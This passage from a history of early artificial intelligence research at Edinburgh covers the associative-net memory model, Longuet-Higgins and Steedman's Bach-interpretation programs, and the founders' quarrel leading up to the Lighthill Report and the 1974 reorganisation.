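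Being able to survive damage reduces the capacity much further. If some of the switches that should be on have failed, a genuine output no longer receives the full count, so the threshold has to come down and the patterns need more lines to remain distinct. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated the best arrangement for a net with a million lines each way:

| Switches still working | Active lines per pattern | Pairs stored | Bits per switch |
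|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.54 |
| 90% | 31 | 370 million | 0.18 |
| 75% | 43 | 160 million | 0.10 |
| 50% | 84 | 39 million | 0.044 |

The same figures apply to an undamaged net that receives only part of the input pattern, because a missing input pulse has the same effect as a broken switch.

### Was it a model of the brain?

The net translates easily into nerve cells. The input lines correspond to the fibres that carry signals out of one set of cells, the output lines to the branches on which another set receives them, and the switches to synapses, the junctions between the two. A synapse turns on when the cells on both sides of it fire together, a rule the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949. The group thought it quite possible that no part of the brain matched their diagram exactly, but believed any efficient memory of this type would have to satisfy their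 formulas.

Van Heerden defended the hologram in *Nature* in January 1970. He argued that it was within a factor of two of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio, and that the net could not recognise an image that had moved or changed size. Willshaw and his colleagues replied that his ratio applied to finding a known fragment in a long text, whereas they were concerned with reconstructing a pattern from a cue. On recognition, they conceded that neither model could yet account for the flexibility of human perception. Their argument about noise was stronger, but van Heerden had identified a real limitation of the net. The correlograph could recognise a displaced pattern, and they had given up that ability for a model that could plausibly exist in nerve tissue.

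The best anatomical support came from David Marr's theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. In their 1970 review, the group interpreted the cerebellum's main output cells in the theory, which appeared slightly before the net, as the output lines of an associative net. The grid of switches also had a precedent in earlier work by Steinbuch, which Kohonen (1972) cited alongside it as the same kind of memory. The Edinburgh group added the mathematics, from which an anatomist could work out how many active lines and how low a density of switched-on synapses to expect.

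### Sequences, typewriters and Bach

The net stores patterns that occur all at once, but speech and music come in order. Longuet-Higgins also worked with Andrew Ortony on how a program could memorise sequences. His computer-assisted typewriter, which Bushell describes as a very rudimentary form of predictive text, had a similar practical use for sequences, since it had to know what usually follows to guess what someone would type next. The group also tested simple question-and-answer exchanges with a computer, and Longuet-Higgins's papers include a "conversation piece" with a machine called Fred. These projects are much less well documented than the memory models.

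In *On Interpreting Bach*, Longuet-Higgins and Steedman asked how a trained listener can correctly write down a melody played without expression. The same black key on a keyboard can be written as C sharp or D flat, and the lengths of the notes do not show where the bars begin. They wrote one program to find the key and another to find the metre, and tested both on the 48 fugue subjects of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*.

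Both programs follow a "rule of congruence". Until a melody has established its key and metre, each note must fit them, unless it fits no possible key or metre. A composer can break the pattern only once the listener knows what it is. The metre program begins with a short unit, usually the first note, and lengthens it as evidence comes in. The ninth fugue of Book I opens with a quaver, so the program starts counting in quavers. The next note is a crotchet, twice as long, and the program changes to crotchets.

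This simple procedure would fail on the second fugue, where a crotchet cuts across the beat. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman noticed that earlier in the tune there is a rhythmic figure consisting of a note, two notes of half its length and then a longer one. They called this figure a "dactyl", after the metrical foot in poetry, and used it to set the unit of metre. By the time the program reaches the crotchet, it has already found the beat, so it treats the crotchet as a syncopation, as a musician would.

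The key program found the right key for all 48 subjects and notated every accidental correctly. The metre program was less successful because it ignored pitch, so it could not work out the metre of a subject whose notes were all the same length, though a good musician can. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman considered its failures as illuminating as its successes, because the failures showed what other information a listener must use. But they had adjusted some of the rules to fit the same 48 subjects, so the results are weaker evidence about how people hear music in general.

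They half apologised for offering the chapter to a volume on machine intelligence. They wrote that their programs did not discover rules for themselves and only expressed the researchers' views of how an educated musician makes sense of a tune. BOXES, by contrast, improved with practice but did not explain how a person balances a pole.

### The School of Epistemics

In 1969 Longuet-Higgins founded the School of Epistemics, an interdisciplinary group for people at Edinburgh interested in the mind. It was separate from the later School of Artificial Intelligence. He defined epistemics as "the construction of formal models of the processes" by which people gain and communicate knowledge and understanding, and he counted perception, thought and language among them. The associative net and the Bach programs both fit this definition, but a robot would fit only if building it helped explain how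 people come to know things.

The school outlasted both the department and Longuet-Higgins's time in Edinburgh. Barry Richards, a philosopher, took over as director when Longuet-Higgins left in 1974. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Teaching*, a page on the history of its courses, the school began a postgraduate programme in 1978 and became the Centre for Cognitive Science in 1985. Longuet-Higgins founded the school two years after he arrived, but the date alone doesn't show whether he found the department too narrow for his interests or just wanted to work with linguists and philosophers as well.

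### Shared work with Michie's group

Longuet-Higgins's group published regularly in Michie's workshop volumes. The holophone appeared in the fourth, the associative net in the fifth and the Bach programs in the sixth. The groups also shared POP-2 and a computer.

There is less sign that the groups worked on the same problems. Freddy brought Michie's and Gregory's people together, but the memory papers have no author from Michie's group, and in *Nature* Longuet-Higgins thanked Crick, who worked in Cambridge, for "provocative comments". Michie's memo functions and the associative net both stored answers for later use and appeared within about a year of each other, yet the net's main papers do not cite memo functions. This may mean only that a table in a computer had little to offer a theory of the brain. Published papers seldom record informal contact, so they cannot show how much the two groups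 talked to each other.

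## Why the founders fell out: testimony, letters and historians' accounts

In his June 2006 interview, Gregory's only comment on the quarrel was that Longuet-Higgins and Michie "didn't get on terribly well together". Howe writes that the founders disagreed from the outset about the nature and aims of research in artificial intelligence, and that relations between them grew worse. Neither man describes a particular argument, so the details have to come from letters, from what the founders published in 1973 and from historians who have worked in the archives.

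### The witnesses

Howe saw most of the quarrel and had ties to both sides. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) describes him as a colleague of Gregory's from the Cambridge psychology department, and in 1969 he and Michie founded the company that sold POP-2. But from 1977 to 1996 he headed the single department the university set up after the founders' arrangements had failed, which gave him some reason to remember the earlier years as unworkable. He cites no documents for the quarrel and wrote more than thirty years after it.

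Gregory had nothing more to gain in 2006, but he had left Edinburgh in 1970 and had no first-hand knowledge of what happened next. Bushell, writing in December 2025, worked from Longuet-Higgins's papers at the Royal Society. They include documents from the time, which neither Howe nor Gregory provides, but they are one man's files and more likely to contain his grievances than Michie's.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used the papers of Michie and James Lighthill, the mathematician who surveyed artificial intelligence for the SRC. Agar's subject is Lighthill's report, but he also quotes the historian James Fleck, whose 1982 study of the field Michie considered "deeply researched", and a letter Lighthill wrote in November 1982. Two advisers had just recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and Lighthill defended himself in the letter by assuring John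 Kingman, who then chaired the research council, that his report had helped the subject to flourish there. It suited Lighthill to believe that the founders' arrangements had been failing before his review.

### Intelligent machines or explanations of the mind

The best evidence of the founders' aims is in their own words. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains a debate about what artificial intelligence was for, including replies to Lighthill's survey by Longuet-Higgins and Michie.

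Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) divided the field by motive. Category A, advanced automation, covered work to replace people with machines at particular jobs, such as reading handwriting or assembling products. Category C used computers to build theories of the brain and functions such as memory and vision. Category B, which he identified mainly with building robots, was the bridge between them. He saw respectable progress in A and C but very little in B, and he doubted that there was a good case for it. Without a bridge, he wrote, A and C would warrant "completely separate treatment" in matters such as research support and departmental organisation. The Edinburgh department, which housed both Michie's robot and Longuet-Higgins's work on theories of memory, was such a bridge.

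Michie had already divided the field in much the same way. Agar found that Michie's 1965 survey for the SRC showed the subject as a dumbbell, with automation at one end and computer-based brain research at the other. The bar between them was a "channel of communication", and Michie put a question mark on it. He placed machine intelligence at the automation end and computational psychology at the other, both close to the bar. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly, which seems likely given how similar the two are. So before the department existed, Michie already thought of his own subject and the study of the mind as separate, and he wanted to connect them but was not sure how.

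Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. He argued in his reply that the main justification for artificial intelligence was that it could help explain human thought. He thought technological projects should be judged like any other engineering work, by their aims, requirements and chances of success.

Longuet-Higgins disagreed with Lighthill only about the brain. He thought Lighthill cared too much about its hardware and too little about its software. Nobody can understand a computing system from its circuits alone, without the logic of its programs, and he believed the same was true of people. A psychological theory written as a program has to be precise, and its defects appear as soon as someone runs it. He predicted that for some time such programs would be more valuable than mathematical models of the brain, even though his own group had published one such model, the associative net, four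 years earlier.

He also needed a name for the sciences that this work would enrich, which he sorted into mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological. He called them the "cognitive sciences", then suggested that the singular might be better because nobody could ultimately study any of them in isolation. Bushell credits this reply with the first use of "cognitive science". The new name, like that of the School of Epistemics, referred to knowledge and thought rather than robots.

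Michie rejected the view that everything of value belonged to A or C. He argued that "Intelligence Theory", his general science of intelligence, remained outside both. Continuing his comparison with aerodynamics, he likened a robot to a wind tunnel, as equipment for testing the theory. He admitted that the theory was still primitive, though he could list results in problem-solving, recognition and learning. He wanted researchers to choose their own problems and the SRC to judge them by how far they advanced computer programming. In Longuet-Higgins's view, a program could advance computer programming and still have no scientific value.

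Michie and Longuet-Higgins clashed most directly over a report by a panel of the SRC's Computing Science Committee, which had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Michie cited the report with approval. Longuet-Higgins, a former chemist, ridiculed it. He complained that the panel had grouped its topics only because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception, and argued that by that test analytical chemistry had at least as good a claim to be machine intelligence.

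Michie and Longuet-Higgins were closer than their tone suggests. Longuet-Higgins would hardly have objected to Michie's view that a program is a theory, and he had some sympathy for basic research on problems that recur in many mental skills, from proving theorems to reading bad handwriting. Michie even proposed in his 1973 reply that the SRC's Engineering Board fund the automation side and its Science Board the side concerned with the brain, although in 1990 he accused Lighthill of forcing a "shotgun divorce" between the two.

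Longuet-Higgins ended his reply by warning that automation pursued without regard to cognitive science would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society". Michie took part in a 1972 meeting at Serbelloni on dangers from machine intelligence. Neither Howe nor Bushell connects that meeting with the quarrel.

The replies date from 1973, so they cannot show that the two men already disagreed in this way when the department began. The only evidence that they did is Howe's memory, with some support from Longuet-Higgins's decision to found the School of Epistemics in 1969.

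Gregory also fits neither side neatly, because he wanted to understand perception but also dreamed of building a machine that could see. In a 1971 paper on robots, Michie's group thanked him for the maxim that the cheapest store of information about the real world is the world itself, which was part of their reason for using a real robot. Agar thinks the saying probably came from the Stanford Research Institute. In June 1973, three years after leaving, Gregory appeared with Michie and John McCarthy in a televised debate with Lighthill. The disagreement over aims therefore explains the rift between Michie and Longuet-Higgins much better than it explains why Gregory left.

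### Administration and computers

Gregory's own reasons for leaving were mostly practical. At Cambridge he had occupied the top floor of a new wing, with a workshop, a darkroom and an echo-free chamber for experiments on sound, and the observatory had lent him a telescope. In Edinburgh he had to run a department and worry about buildings, and he found the city beautiful but freezing and too far from anywhere he wanted to be. Bristol was nearer London and offered him a laboratory in its medical school that he could move straight into. According to Bushell, the Medical Research Council provided the money. Gregory also mentioned the bad relations between his two colleagues as one problem among several.

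Gregory had handled much of the department's routine business as chairman, and his departure led to a new dispute over who should take it on. Bushell gives this as one reason for the growing friction. Neither remaining founder was an obvious candidate, since Longuet-Higgins held a research professorship and Michie had already served as chairman and had the robot project and the annual workshops to look after. But the issue could not have caused much trouble before 1970, while Gregory was doing the work, so it does not explain the disagreements that Howe dates to the beginning.

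Bushell also reports competition for access to computers. He does not say who was competing for which machine, and no other witness mentions the competition. His account is plausible, though, because the groups shared one small computer, and robot vision and simulations of memory both needed a lot of calculation.

By 1973 Michie was asking for an American machine, the DEC System 10. He considered its design superior, but he argued mainly that the big American laboratories wrote their software for it and British researchers could not use those programs without one. Longuet-Higgins did not mention the machine in his reply, but he told the SRC to ask what material resources any machine intelligence project would demand. Edinburgh was then pressing the council to buy a System 10.

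### Michie and Longuet-Higgins

The evidence about personal relations is the thinnest. The two men began well enough, publishing a joint paper in 1966 and, by Bushell's account, having enthusiastic discussions before the move. Fleck wrote that Michie had a "rather swashbuckling style" of directing large team projects whose goals could be linked to industry. Longuet-Higgins published with one or two collaborators at a time, on problems he could reduce to a few equations or a short program. Each may well have found the other's way of working irritating, though none of the witnesses describes an incident.

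In a harsher letter of 1982, Lighthill blamed difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and was pleased that Michie had since "moved to the sidelines". He implied that Michie was the difficulty. Gregory's own account gives this little support, since he blamed the job and the place far more than any colleague. Lighthill also left out his own part in Longuet-Higgins's departure. Bushell thinks that Longuet-Higgins damaged his relationship with Michie, and probably hastened his own departure, by refusing to defend the department's work against Lighthill's report.

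### From department to School

When Gregory resigned in 1970, the university turned the department into the School of Artificial Intelligence, which had four units with departmental status and was run by a steering committee. Howe took over the Bionics Research Laboratory, which kept its name. Michie's group became the Department of Machine Intelligence, and Longuet-Higgins's became the Theoretical Psychology Unit, "much to the disgust of some local psychologists", Howe recalls. Bernard Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit joined the school as the Department of Computational Logic.

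With a committee in charge, no single professor had to run everything, and Michie and Longuet-Higgins no longer had to agree on what their subject was. But Howe says the tensions continued. Bushell found that the university also considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a new, independent department. He does not mention the School, so this may have been an early version of the same plan or a later attempt to separate the two men further. Outsiders could easily miss the change, as the SRC's 1973 collection still gave Michie's address as the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception.

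### Why the SRC turned to Lighthill

Howe says that the SRC, the School's main sponsor, invited Lighthill to review the field because it had learned of the discord. But Lighthill said the council needed a general view of artificial intelligence because it was receiving more and more applications for research in the field, from many disciplines, and that its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider to provide it.

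Bushell reports that Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, both wanted more funding for expensive American computers, while the SRC worried that the research was not delivering what its supporters had promised. Stuart Sutherland of Sussex, who defended category B in the 1973 collection, wanted British researchers to have an American machine, but even he thought there were too few of them for the council to spend a sum such as £1,000,000 profitably straight away.

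In his 1990 article, Michie gives a more specific trigger. He says Flowers read a draft of the SRC's computing review, which favoured more support for machine intelligence, and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis, without going through the council. Michie also claims that the council had already published the review by then, which cannot be right. The review came out in June 1972, and Lighthill was already in the middle of his survey when he wrote to Michie that February. Agar traces the correspondence between Flowers and Lighthill back to September 1971.

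Michie's memory of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh changed too. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but had not wanted anyone to operate it or explain it to him.

Agar found that the SRC gave Lighthill early direction, so the report was less independent than it appeared. He attributes its criticisms mainly to Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. Neither point depends on a quarrel in Edinburgh. Such a quarrel would also have been an odd reason to survey a whole field, since the SRC could have investigated the School directly.

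Howe may still be partly right that the discord helped prompt the report. A council considering an expensive computer for Edinburgh would naturally want to know whether the people there could share it. Lighthill could easily have heard about the quarrel while writing, since he listed Howe, Meltzer, all three founders and the principal, Michael Swann, among his sources. His remark about "departmental organisation" may well reflect what they told him. But there is better evidence that the report was commissioned because of the rising number of applications and the cost of computers, and Howe cites no document showing that the discord was also a reason.

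### The settlement of 1974

Michie's robot project suffered first. He dates its cancellation to February 1973, two months before the SRC published Lighthill's report, which had already been circulating privately in government.

The University Court then appointed a committee under the physicist Norman Feather to review artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. It consulted people inside and outside the university. Fleck wrote that the concentration of talent and the "surfeit of publicity" attracted hostility from other departments. He thought the predominance of research over teaching was perhaps the main cause, because those departments had heavy teaching loads. What these colleagues told the committee is unknown, but the undergraduate courses that followed its review partly addressed their complaint.

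In 1974 Feather's committee recommended that the university keep research in artificial intelligence but reorganise it. The university replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, with Meltzer as its first head. None of the three founders belonged to the new department. The university gave Michie a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins resigned and went to Sussex, just outside Brighton, where he and Gregory had once hoped to establish their brain institute.

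Lighthill claimed in his 1982 letter that the atmosphere his report created had allowed the university to make these arrangements, and that Swann had agreed with him. The dates fit his account, though Howe attributes the review to the School's failure to reduce the tensions. Lighthill also claimed that the subject then flourished, which is only partly true. Howe credits the new department with outstanding work, including Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that influenced Japan's national computing project in the 1980s. But the department stayed small until government funding resumed in 1983.
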